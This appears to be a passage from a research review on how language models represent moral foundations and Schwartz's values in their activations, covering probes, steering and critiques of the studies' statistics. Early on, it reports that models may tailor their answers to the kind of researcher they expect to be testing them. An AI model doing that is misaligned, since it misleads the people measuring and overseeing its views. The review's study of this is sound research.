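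The language results also suggest a rule rather than random changes to each model's default, because the effect of a language depends on the topic and the models share much of the pattern. The average neutral points of ten models predicted those of the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61. The models may have learned similar associations from similar text, although the shared translations could also explain some of the agreement.

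The right reading therefore seems to depend on the issue and the model. Even where a default exists, it may be hard to observe. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used ordinary survey questions as their neutral baseline and found that one side's framing moved answers by 0.74 points and the other side's by 0.23. Answers may have moved less when the framing conflicted with the models' defaults, or the survey questions may not have been neutral. Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel found in 2026 that scores on political tests change when the prompt states a different identity for the person asking, and they suspect that models adjust their answers to suit the kind of person who would run such a test. If they are right, even answers to plain survey questions are partly tailored to the researcher.

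## How moral foundations are encoded inside a model

A model's answers about abortion can change with the user, the wording and the language, so they are an unreliable guide to what it has learned about morality. Some researchers study the model's activations instead. They feed in short texts about cruelty, betrayal or disobedience and check whether texts about the same moral concern produce a shared pattern of activations. This avoids refusal and flattery because the researchers don't ask the model for an opinion.

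### Two ways to find a direction

Both common methods look for a concept direction, along which the activations of texts about care, for example, differ from those of other texts. The simpler method is the difference in means. Yu and colleagues average the activations of texts about one foundation (set $A$), average those of contrasting texts (set $B$), and subtract:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A}\mathbf{h}_i - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B}\mathbf{h}_j$$

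Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the activation for text $i$ at one layer. They then rescale $\mathbf{v}$ to length 1, since only its direction matters.

The other method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b),$$

the probability that a text is about care. Training adjusts the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for care texts and close to 0 for the others. The weights, rescaled to length 1, are the probe's direction.

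With either method, researchers score a new text by projecting its activation onto the direction. They multiply each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and add up the products. A high score means the text's activation lies far along the direction.

Suppose that activations had only two numbers and that six texts gave these values:

| Text | Activation | Score with difference in means | Score with probe |
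|---|---|---|---|
| Care 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Care 2 | (4, 2) | 4 | 1.41 |
| Care 3 | (6, 4) | 6 | 1.41 |
| Neutral 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral 2 | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Neutral 3 | (4, 4) | 4 | 0 |

The care texts average (4, 2) and the neutral texts (2, 2). The difference in means is (2, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to unit length, so this method scores each text by its first number. That puts the third neutral text above the first care text. A well-trained probe would have a direction near (0.71, −0.71), which separates the groups perfectly. If both numbers also rise with the length of a text, the probe has learned to subtract the effect of length, which the difference in means leaves in. A new text at (5, 2) would score 5 by the difference in means and 2.12 by the probe.

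Researchers compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the example it is 0.71. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found cosines of 0.67 to 0.72 between the two methods' directions for the same foundation in a real model, so "the care direction" depends noticeably on the method used to find it.

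Probes can also overfit. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and when there are more numbers than training texts, a probe can nearly always separate those texts perfectly, even if it has to rely on accidental quirks. Only its accuracy on new texts is evidence that it has found a general pattern.

### Testing the directions on Reddit posts

Yu and colleagues studied two models in January 2026 and later extended the work to 14, the base and post-trained versions of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They started with a published set of short scenes that each violate one moral foundation, and had GPT-5 mini write more until they had about 200 per foundation. Another 200 or so scenes break a social convention without being immoral. Each foundation's direction runs from the model's average representation of these scenes to its average representation of the scenes that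 violate the foundation.

They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled by foundation. They kept only posts with a single, confident label and had used none of them to build the directions. If the authority direction captures something general, posts about authority should score higher on it than posts without moral content.

Posts about a moral foundation tended to score higher than baseline posts, but only by a little. One measure is the chance that a randomly chosen post about a foundation outscores a randomly chosen baseline post, where 0.5 means no separation. Across the seven base models, the median was 0.611 for authority, the best-separated foundation, and 0.562 for loyalty, the worst. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest average over the five foundations, at 0.661. These figures slightly overstate the separation because Yu and colleagues measured each foundation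 at the layer where it separated best. The first version of their paper described a "robust representational alignment" with human moral perceptions, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support.

The revised paper also divides each gap between groups of texts by the spread of scores within the groups before comparing layers or models. Activations get longer from layer to layer, so the raw gap grows even if the groups overlap as much as before. The first version, from January, did not make this adjustment, so the gap between moral and non-moral posts seemed to widen sharply in the last few layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

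### Uneven changes after post-training

Post-training made the foundations easier to separate in Llama and Mistral, but in Qwen2.5 separation usually fell or stayed about the same. Some of these changes are small enough that their direction depends on the measure. It flipped in 5 of 35 cases when Yu and colleagues switched from the standardized gap to the coin-toss measure.

The Llama models encoded fairness especially poorly. In both versions of the 8-billion-parameter model and in the 70-billion-parameter base model, posts about fairness scored lower on the fairness direction than the baseline posts did. The post-trained 70-billion-parameter model was the only one of the four with no such reversal for any of the five foundations. However, the larger Qwen2.5 models had more reversals in their middle layers than the smallest one, so neither size nor post-training reliably reduces reversals.

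The fairness direction came from scenes such as queue-jumping and cheating, and people on Reddit may discuss fairness in quite different terms. A direction that fits the scenes can therefore give reversed scores for the posts, so a reversed score doesn't mean that Llama represents fairness as bad.

### Breaking a direction into smaller features

A single direction can mix several concepts. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* traces this problem to superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

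$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of one feature, $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is active, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but forces nearly all the $f_i$ to be zero. The autoencoders that Yu and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B had about 131,000 features, of which 64 were active for a typical token. Training uses no concept labels, so the features provide a check on directions that researchers built from labelled scenes.

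For each foundation and layer, Yu and colleagues picked the ten features whose directions had the highest cosine similarity to the foundation's direction. They then found the web passages that activated each feature most strongly and had GPT-5.1 describe what the passages had in common. Five people who knew Moral Foundations Theory checked the features that GPT-5.1 had assigned to a foundation and corrected about 8% of cases.

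Care split into separate, recognizable features for physical suffering and emotional distress. Other labels are less convincing. One Llama feature assigned to authority responds to mentions of assistants, including "assistant professor", and another responds to polite expert advice, such as tips for dealing with clutter. A feature assigned to fairness concerns the quality of scientific studies. GPT-5.1 identified no features as loyalty with high confidence, which Yu and colleagues attribute to their limited sample of web pages. The features show that the authority direction reflects a good deal of language about offices, rules and institutions, much of which has nothing to do with whether people should obey.

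### Six probes and a shared component

To study how the foundations' directions are related, Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes on base models from the research institute Ai2, one for each of the five original foundations and one for liberty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training sentences in pairs, each with one sentence that involves a foundation and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs and tested on eight new ones.

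Every probe reached 100% accuracy at some layer, but with only 16 test sentences, the true accuracy could be as low as 79%. The contrast with the Reddit results is still large, and the texts probably explain much of it. One program generated both the training and the test sentences here, whereas Yu and colleagues trained on tidy scenes and tested on Reddit posts.

The study distinguishes three ways in which the six directions could be arranged:

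| Pattern | Cosines between the directions | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Close to 1 | One general signal that a text is about morality |
| Isolation | Close to 0 | Separate signals with nothing in common |
| Integration | Clearly between the two | Separate signals that share a component |

In OLMo-2 1B, the smallest model, the average cosine between the moral directions was about 0.26 in the layers where they were stable. This is an angle of about 75 degrees, so the directions are far from merging into one. To check that they are also not simply unrelated, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013, which is almost a right angle.

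The choice of neutral sentences strongly affects this comparison. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences, the average cosine between the concepts' directions rose to 0.53, because all six directions included whatever was peculiar to that set. Each moral probe has its own matched neutral sentences, which avoids this problem.

A replication with the published moral scenes lacks that protection. Reblitz-Richardson used five scenes per foundation, contrasted them all with the same neutral texts and found an average cosine of 0.62 at one layer of OLMo-2 7B. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as support for integration and attributes the high figure to the small sample. But six unrelated concepts had reached 0.53 with a shared neutral set, so the replication provides little evidence about morality in particular.

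The same replication showed that the directions depend heavily on the texts used to compute them. The cosine between the direction from the published scenes and the one from Claude's sentences was only 0.07 for authority, and the highest for any foundation was 0.21, for liberty. Random directions in that model would typically have cosines much closer to zero, so the overlap is real. Five scenes are too few to give a precise direction, but the two sets of texts about authority still produced directions 86 degrees apart, which is a reason for caution in naming a direction after a moral foundation.

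Reblitz-Richardson first defines "integration" as a geometry that reflects known relationships from moral psychology, and calls it a precondition for moral reasoning. The cosines establish only the weaker part of this definition, that the directions are distinct and share something.

### How early the pattern appears

Ai2 publishes copies of OLMo-2 1B from the early part of its pretraining, so Reblitz-Richardson could repeat the measurements on 37 of them.

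| Training step | Average cosine | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

At step 0, the model has random weights and the probes do no better than guessing. Within a few thousand steps, next-token prediction produces directions that separate moral from neutral sentences, although the training texts aren't labeled by foundation. After step 5,000, the directions slowly diverge again.

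The paper reports that this geometry settles well before accuracy stops improving, though the gap is short. The cosine had nearly peaked by step 2,000, when accuracy was 87%, and both had essentially reached their final levels by step 5,000.

### Do the individualizing and binding groups appear?

If the model organized morality as the theory does, care, fairness and liberty would have high cosines with one another, and so would loyalty, authority and sanctity. These are the cosines at layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B:

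| | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Care** | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| **Fairness** | – | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **Liberty** | – | – | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| **Loyalty** | – | – | – | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| **Authority** | – | – | – | – | 0.30 |

The average is practically the same for pairs within the two groups (0.265) and pairs that cross them (0.260). Liberty is closer to loyalty and authority than to care or fairness.

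Reblitz-Richardson tested this formally by comparing the theory's split with every other way of dividing six foundations into two groups of three. The $p$-value is the share of divisions that fit the data at least as well as the theory's split. There are only ten possible divisions, so even if the theory's split fitted best, $p$ would be 1/10, or 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Testing more sentences wouldn't lower this minimum, because it comes from the number of foundations.

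The test therefore can't confirm the theory's groups, and a high $p$-value can't rule out a small effect. The actual $p$-values were between 0.40 and 0.80, with a median of 0.55, which is what a random split would get on average. It would be more informative to resample the sentences and put a margin of error on the gap between 0.265 and 0.260, as Reblitz-Richardson already did for the average cosine.

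Results in the appendix to Yu and colleagues' revised paper support the same conclusion. The researchers built directions that contrast one foundation with another and measured how far apart these directions placed the Reddit posts. Loyalty and authority were very close in all 14 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12, and sanctity was far from the other foundations in 12. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the distance from authority was 0.07 for loyalty and 0.82 for sanctity, although the theory puts all three in the binding group.

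These results agree with the cosines from OLMo better than one might expect, given that the studies used different models, texts and measures. Loyalty and authority are the closest pair in the table, and fairness is slightly closer to authority than to care. The studies seem to disagree about sanctity, because a clustering program grouped it with care in 10 of OLMo's 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable. But care and sanctity also have the lowest average cosines in the table (0.23 and 0.24), and the program has to assign every foundation to a cluster. It may have grouped them because neither resembles the other four, which would fit what Yu and colleagues found.

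Karami, Zandi and Hatami (2025), in *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models*, reach a different conclusion. They found moral foundations easiest to read from the middle layers of several mid-sized models, and report a hierarchy of similarities consistent with Moral Foundations Theory. Their method compares whole patterns of similarity, so the results can support the theory because some of its predictions hold, such as the closeness of loyalty and authority, even if a different grouping would fit better. That may explain part of the disagreement, along with differences in the models and texts.

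Yu and colleagues first attributed the closeness of fairness, loyalty and authority in Llama to its post-training, which rewards a model for being unbiased, helpful and obedient at once. Their later results weaken this explanation for loyalty and authority, because the two are also close in all seven base models. Post-training may still tighten the cluster, which was most compact in three post-trained models. A model without the two groups isn't necessarily unlike humans, because the relations between foundations also vary between human societies, according to cross-cultural research that Yu and colleagues cite.

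### Moral dilemmas

Reblitz-Richardson also examined texts in which two foundations conflict. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony. Claude wrote 20 such dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations, again with matched neutral texts. A new probe learned a direction for each pair.

If a dilemma is simply care plus authority, its direction should lie in the flat plane that contains the care and authority directions. The share of the dilemma direction inside that plane is

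$$S = \lVert \text{proj}_{A,B}(\mathbf{w}_{\text{dilemma}}) \rVert^2,$$

which is 1 if the direction lies entirely in the plane and 0 if it is at right angles to it. The average peak was 0.118 for the two foundations in the dilemma and 0.044 for pairs that had nothing to do with it. So the conflicting foundations do leave a trace, but 88% of the direction lies elsewhere. The two foundations contributed almost equally to the part inside the plane.

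The results don't establish either part of the paper's conclusion, that the model represents moral tension itself and that it hasn't already resolved it. The dilemmas are short stories, while the foundation directions come from plain statements, and the study's own analysis suggests that this difference in style accounts for much of the unexplained 88%. Stories in which care and authority support the same act would be a better comparison, because they would match the dilemmas' style without the conflict. The equal contributions could also reflect only that both subjects are in the text. A model could represent a nurse, a patient and a protocol equally well and still favor the nurse every time.

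### Do separate directions support moral pluralism?

In January, Yu and colleagues argued that models separate moral content into "multiple, irreducible geometric dimensions." They said this supports moral pluralism, the view that morality has several distinct foundations, over Schein and Gray's harm account. But the harm account also allows for separate dimensions.

Someone who condemns every act strictly in proportion to the harm they see in it would still mention friends, teams and countries when writing about betrayal, and bodies, food and churches when writing about sanctity. A model trained on that writing would need to tell these subjects apart to predict the next word, so a probe could find separate directions for betrayal and sanctity.

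The way researchers write the scenes makes separation even more likely. Yu and colleagues' instructions for scenes of emotional harm ruled out physical harm, threats, authority roles and conflicts between groups. These exclusions keep the labels distinct, but they also remove the overlap that matters to the harm account, since betrayal and disobedience often hurt someone in real life.

Probes also rely on labels to separate the foundations. When Reblitz-Richardson had a program group the moral activations of OLMo-2 7B without labels, the groups barely matched the foundations. The best agreement was 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A probe can detect the differences between foundations, but they aren't the main way the activations vary.

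The component that the six directions share doesn't settle the dispute either, because Schein and Gray could call it perceived harm and a pluralist could call it moral relevance. In a fairer test, people would rate how much harm they see in each text. Researchers could then check whether, among texts with equal ratings, a foundation's direction still helps predict how wrong people find the act. If it didn't, the harm account would gain support regardless of how many separate directions there were.

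The argument from separation, if applied consistently, would also count against Moral Foundations Theory, because loyalty and authority hardly separate in any of the 14 models. Yu and colleagues are more careful in their appendix than in their January conclusion. In the appendix, they warn against treating the distances between foundations as a direct test of the theory as an account of human morality. In their limitations section, they leave open how the results relate to Schein and Gray's theory.

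### Emotional tone and machine-written texts

Betrayal and cruelty are upsetting as well as wrong, so a direction that seems to encode morality may partly encode emotion. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) suggests that models may learn from their training text to associate emotional cues with moral evaluations.

Reblitz-Richardson's non-moral probes don't rule this out. Only one of the six was for sentiment, and there is no reason why sentiment, tense and grammaticality should share a component. The moral foundations have at least two things in common, morality and emotional charge, and either could produce the cosine of 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and identifies the missing control, a set of probes for emotional but morally neutral texts, such as grief after a natural death. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*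 uses another design that would also work, rewriting each situation with a positive or a negative emotion while leaving the act unchanged. A purely moral direction should give both versions about the same score.

A moral direction can pick up other kinds of value as well as emotion. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) built a moral direction by subtracting the average activation for bad acts from the average for good ones, and built similar directions for grammaticality and price. The three lay close together in almost all the models they tested. The models' answers also mixed morality with grammar. Qwen2.5-7B rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, although the sentence is grammatically correct. A sentence about paying for clean water in villages got 9.29. In people's ratings of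 the same set of sentences, morality and grammar were unrelated. The paper reports that emotional tone didn't explain the overlap between morality and price, so part of what looks like moral value may be a broader representation of good and bad.

Machine-written texts add another risk. A language model that writes 200 scenes about loyalty and 200 about social conventions, each from its own prompt, may phrase the two sets differently, and the difference in means will then include phrasing as well as moral content. Yu and colleagues had 39 people, mostly doctoral students, rate how wrong the acts were in original and generated scenes. The averages were 3.45 and 3.31 on a five-point scale, close enough to count as equivalent, but scenes can match in wrongness and still differ in style. The Reddit posts are a much better safeguard, though the separation was weakest on them.

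### Recognizing a concern and holding it

A model can recognize a moral concern in a text without sharing it. After 5,000 steps of pretraining, OLMo-2 1B already had directions for all six foundations, long before anyone had trained it to answer questions or behave in a particular way. It learned those directions by predicting text written by people whose moral views differ widely.

Reblitz-Richardson accepts that a probe identifies where information is readable but can't show that the model uses it. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the activations and checking whether the answers change. Yu and colleagues did this and found that changing activations along most of the directions shifted the models' questionnaire scores.

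## How Schwartz's values and other taxonomies are encoded

Schwartz's circle specifies how close every pair of values should be, whereas Moral Foundations Theory only sorts its foundations into two groups. Researchers can therefore compare Schwartz's circle with a model's activations in much more detail. If a model organizes values as people do, neighbouring values should have similar directions in its activations, and values on opposite sides of the circle should have dissimilar ones.

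### What the circle implies for activations

If $n$ values are evenly spaced around the circle, the directions for two values that are $k$ steps apart should have a cosine of

$$\cos\left(k \times \frac{360^\circ}{n}\right).$$

For 20 values, this is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart, and −1 for opposites. Suppose that activations had only three numbers and that a model had these directions for four values, listed in their order around the circle:

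| Value | Direction | Direction minus the average |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Power | (2, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Security | (2, −1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| Universalism | (2, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |

Self-direction and security are opposite each other on the circle, yet their directions have a cosine of 0.6. All four directions have the same large first number, which might only reflect that every text used to find them describes someone making a choice. Subtracting the average direction removes this shared part, which lowers the cosine to −1. It also lowers the cosine for self-direction and power, which are a quarter of the circle apart, from 0.8 to 0. The same directions can therefore seem to contradict the theory before the subtraction and match it perfectly afterward, although opposite values are the least similar pairs in both cases.

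Subtracting the average always makes some cosines negative, but it doesn't ensure that the negative ones belong to opposites. With 20 directions of equal length after the subtraction, it only forces the average cosine down to −1/19, or about −0.05.

Principal component analysis turns the directions into a map. It subtracts the average, finds the two axes along which the directions differ most, and plots them on those axes. In the example, the map is a square with opposite values at opposite corners. Procrustes analysis then rotates, flips and rescales the map to fit Schwartz's circle as closely as possible. The score is

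$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared distances that remain after fitting}}{\text{squared distances of the circle's points from its centre}}.$$

The example scores 1, but it would score 0.25 if power and security swapped places. Four values can be arranged around a circle in only three ways, ignoring rotations and flips. One arrangement scores 1 and the other two score 0.25, so random labels score 0.5 on average, and a score of 0.6 for four groups is only slightly better than random.

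### Three tests of the circle

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, looked for Schwartz's ten values in Llama-2-7b-chat. Their first texts about security, written by GPT-4o, often mentioned finance and digital devices, while the contrasting texts rarely did. They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each text so that the person acted on the opposite value in the same situation. This raised the overlap between the two sets' 25 most frequent words from 3 to 17. They then used a linear probe to find a direction for each value.

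In layer 15, values from the same broad group, such as conservation, had similar directions, but so did some opposed values, including security and self-direction. Jin and colleagues conclude that the model's understanding of values partly conflicts with humans' understanding, which could create unpredictable risks.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied the values that models express rather than just recognize. It built directions from models' own answers to 26,334 real user messages. Each model answered once without a system prompt and once with a prompt telling it to prioritize a value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value, and the difference in means between the two groups gave one direction for unprompted values and another for prompted ones. For each value, the study also computed a shared axis, which captures what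 the two directions have in common.

They call the unprompted directions "intrinsic", but these can still depend on the topic. Someone who asks for holiday ideas may get adventurous suggestions even if the model doesn't generally favour stimulation.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two principal components captured 72.5% of the variation among the ten shared axes, compared with the 22% one would expect from ten unrelated directions. The axes therefore lie fairly close to a plane, as a circle requires. The Procrustes scores show how well their order matches Schwartz's:

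| Model | Four groups | Shuffled labels | Random directions | Ten values | Shuffled labels | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Shuffled labels already score about 0.5 for the four groups, which weakens Han and colleagues' claim that the alignment is strong. For the ten values, the correct order scores higher than shuffled labels in all three models, so the axes follow the circle to some extent. But random directions score just as well in two of the models, perhaps because they spread out more evenly on the map. A score below 0.3 is a poor fit in any case.

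*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the circle. It uses 20 values, the 19 in Schwartz's refined list plus objectivity, which earlier researchers had added for analysing arguments. Its dataset has about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one meant to be neutral about it. Most of the value-laden answers come from real arguments that annotators had labelled by value.

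The researchers subtracted the average of the 20 directions and compared the cosines for all 190 pairs with the circle's predictions. Their main measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the pairs are in exactly the predicted order of similarity. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Source of the directions | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Average activations, without contrasting texts | 0.22 | 0.13 |
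| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Vector trained to make the value's answer more likely | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Vector trained with preference optimization | 0.12 | −0.01 |

The match improved with model size, from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter one, using the difference in means for both. The comparison between model families is less clear because the paper reports a correlation of 0.37 for Llama-3.1-8B there but 0.50 with the same method elsewhere. The higher figure would put Llama ahead of the newer Qwen.

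A correlation of 0.51 means the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ranking. The paper's p-values (below 10⁻¹³) overstate the certainty, because they treat the 190 pairs as independent although they all come from the same 20 directions. Some of the similarity may also arise because annotators often labelled one argument with several values, so related values can share training texts. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured arguments with a single label, the two best correlations for the base model fell to 0.32 and 0.31. The correlation for plain activations also fell, to 0.12, so the change of sample probably explains part of the drop. Paraphrasing all the texts made little difference.

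Abootorabi and colleagues also tested the individualizing and binding groups of Moral Foundations Theory. Using the difference in means, they found that the average cosine was about 0.10 higher within the groups than between them, whereas Reblitz-Richardson had found practically no difference. But Abootorabi and colleagues used slightly different groups, splitting fairness into equality and proportionality and counting proportionality as binding. Yu and colleagues had already found fairness closer to authority than to care in most models, so this change may have made the results fit the theory better.

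### Why the studies disagree about opposites

The two studies that found signs of the circle subtracted the average direction, while Jin and colleagues compared the original directions. As in the four-value example, a large shared part could make security and self-direction look similar even if they differ as Schwartz would expect.

The part that Jin and colleagues' directions share may be approval. When they converted the directions from a newer Llama model into words, they got "perseverance" for achievement, "diligence" for security, "reverence" for tradition and "kindness" for universalism. These are all virtues, and Cho and colleagues found that models mix different kinds of goodness. The security and self-direction directions were similar even though "freely" was typical of the texts that contrasted with security, which should have pushed the two apart. This suggests that they share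 something substantial. Jin and colleagues published their texts, so anyone could test this by subtracting the average.

Abootorabi and colleagues had a clear reason to subtract it. Most of their value-laden answers support a proposal, while the "neutral" ones raise objections such as cost or side effects. Every direction therefore contains a difference between support and objection that is unrelated to the particular value.

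Schwartz makes a similar correction when scoring people's questionnaires, but even after correction, the opposition between values can be weak. In the conversations studied in *Value Faces* (2026), scores corrected for each participant had an average correlation of 0.26 for neighbouring values and only −0.17 for opposed ones. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) notes that real texts can express tension or compromise between opposed values. A story about giving up freedom for safety involves both security and self-direction, so it makes sense for a model to represent them together.

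The results also conflict less than they seem to, because many pairs of values can be misplaced even when the rank correlation is 0.5. Jin and colleagues tested an older, post-trained model, and Abootorabi and colleagues found that post-training weakened the match with Schwartz's circle. Similar directions for security and self-direction are therefore weak evidence that a model's values conflict with human values.

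### Changing the activations

Jin and colleagues and Han and colleagues both steered models by adding value directions to their activations. Jin and colleagues add only as much as the probe requires. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the current activation, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and constant, and $P_0$ is the probability that the probe should reach, the step along the value direction is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sigma^{-1}(P_0) - (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}.$$

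The numerator is how far the probe's score falls short of the target, and the denominator converts this gap into a distance. If the score already meets the target, the activation doesn't change. A separate classifier, called a gate, switches steering off for prompts that don't concern the value.

Three people judged the answers of Llama-2-7b-chat and found that steering made the model prioritise the intended value in 79% to 87% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when it was prompted to play someone with that value. Steering worked about as well when the model was prompted to violate the value. Without the gate, however, steering lowered the model's average score on four subjects from the knowledge test MMLU from 0.476 to 0.272, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. With the gate, the average was 0.455.

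Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured the change in the target value:

| Test in English | Unprompted direction | Prompted direction |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, from 1 to 6 | +1.86 | +2.44 |
| Written answers, from 0 to 10 | +1.03 | +1.12 |

The prompted direction moved the questionnaire score by almost half the scale but the written answers by only about a tenth, so relying on the questionnaire alone would exaggerate the effect. Directions found in English also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean.

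Han and colleagues isolated what was particular to each direction by removing its overlap with the other. Averaged over the five languages, the questionnaire gain then fell from 1.74 to 0.47 for the unprompted direction, but only from 2.21 to 1.62 for the prompted one. So telling a model to hold a value adds something that its ordinary answers lack. This added component was similar across the ten values, and it made models more compliant with instructions on some other tasks. For achievement, the unprompted direction promoted words like "work" and "project", while the prompted one promoted "achievement" and "goals", which suggests that a model told to value achievement talks about it more openly.

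A direction can change a model's answers without fitting Schwartz's circle of values. In Qwen3.5-9B, the vector that Abootorabi and colleagues trained to make the answer matching a value more likely raised the share of such answers by 9.6 percentage points, close to the 11.7 points for the difference in means, but its geometry barely matched Schwartz's. The paper suggests that such vectors exploit shortcuts. In Llama-3.1-8B, though, the trained vectors raised the share by only 6 to 7.5 points, compared with 17.6 for the difference in means.

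Abootorabi and colleagues also checked how steering towards one value affected the others. With the directions that fitted the circle better, it tended to raise neighbouring values more than opposed ones. They describe this as suppressing opposed values, but they first subtracted the average effects of each steered value and each tested value. An opposed value could therefore count as suppressed even if it rose, as long as it rose less than expected from those averages.

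### Taxonomies built from models' answers

Schwartz designed his values to describe people, and a chatbot may have priorities that they don't cover. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, started from the old idea in psychology that the values that matter in a society leave words in its language. A language model extracted value-laden statements from a large collection of model outputs, and another named the value behind each one. After dropping near-duplicates, the researchers scored 33 models on the remaining values, each under 21 prompts that told it what to value. Principal component analysis then grouped values that rose and fell together into five factors:

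| Factor | Typical values | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.96 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.92 |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | 0.84 |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.76 |
| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence, logic | 0.72 |

Risk-taking opposed rule-following, much as openness to change opposes conservation on Schwartz's circle. But the prompts assigned values to the models, so these patterns may partly reflect which values models act out together on request.

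Ye and colleagues report that their factors fit held-out data better than Schwartz's values, but the evidence is suggestive at best. On one index of fit, where psychologists usually want at least 0.90, the factors scored 0.68, Schwartz's four groups 0.56 and his ten values 0.23. On another index, the factors did slightly worse. The factors also had an advantage, because the researchers built them from half of the same data, whereas a program assigned the individual values to Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning. When the researchers used each system to predict which of two models was safer, predictions from the factors were right 87% of the time and those from Schwartz's groups 81%, with margins of error of ±9 and ±15 points.

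In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values Claude expressed in real conversations. From 700,000 conversations in February 2025, they kept 308,210 that called for subjective judgment. They used Claude to identify the values in its answers, and human reviewers agreed with its labels in 98.8% of the cases they checked. The study found 3,307 values in five broad domains: practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge and truth), social, protective and personal. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%).

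Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of the total. Huang and colleagues found counterparts in their list for all of Schwartz's values, but few of the human frameworks they examined included values like logical coherence. They count any consideration that appears to guide an answer as a value, which is a much broader definition than Schwartz's. A listed value like professionalism may therefore often describe the assistant's job more than a priority that competes with others.

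A follow-up, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, combined the 3,307 values into 339 and reduced these to four axes, including warmth versus rigour and deference versus caution. The axes separate the company's models plausibly, with Sonnet 4.6 warmer and Opus 4.7 more cautious, but they capture only 15% of the variation in which values appear together.

The two model-derived schemes also differ. In Ye and colleagues' data, social responsibility, which includes empathy, rose with rationality, whereas warmth and rigour are at opposite ends of Anthropic's axis. Empathy and warmth aren't the same, but the difference suggests that such taxonomies depend heavily on the models, prompts and conversations used to build them. Neither study tested whether its categories correspond to directions in activations.

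### Comparing models with people or describing them well

The best argument for using a human taxonomy is that people have already answered the same questions, so models can be compared with them. A taxonomy built only from models' answers couldn't support that comparison. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed 106 models and about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey in one space with a dimension for each of Schwartz's ten values. Most models were further from the closest country than any two countries were from each other. About 92% of this gap came from differences in averages and the rest from differences in spread. These figures depend on survey answers, and models' answers can change with prompts and settings.

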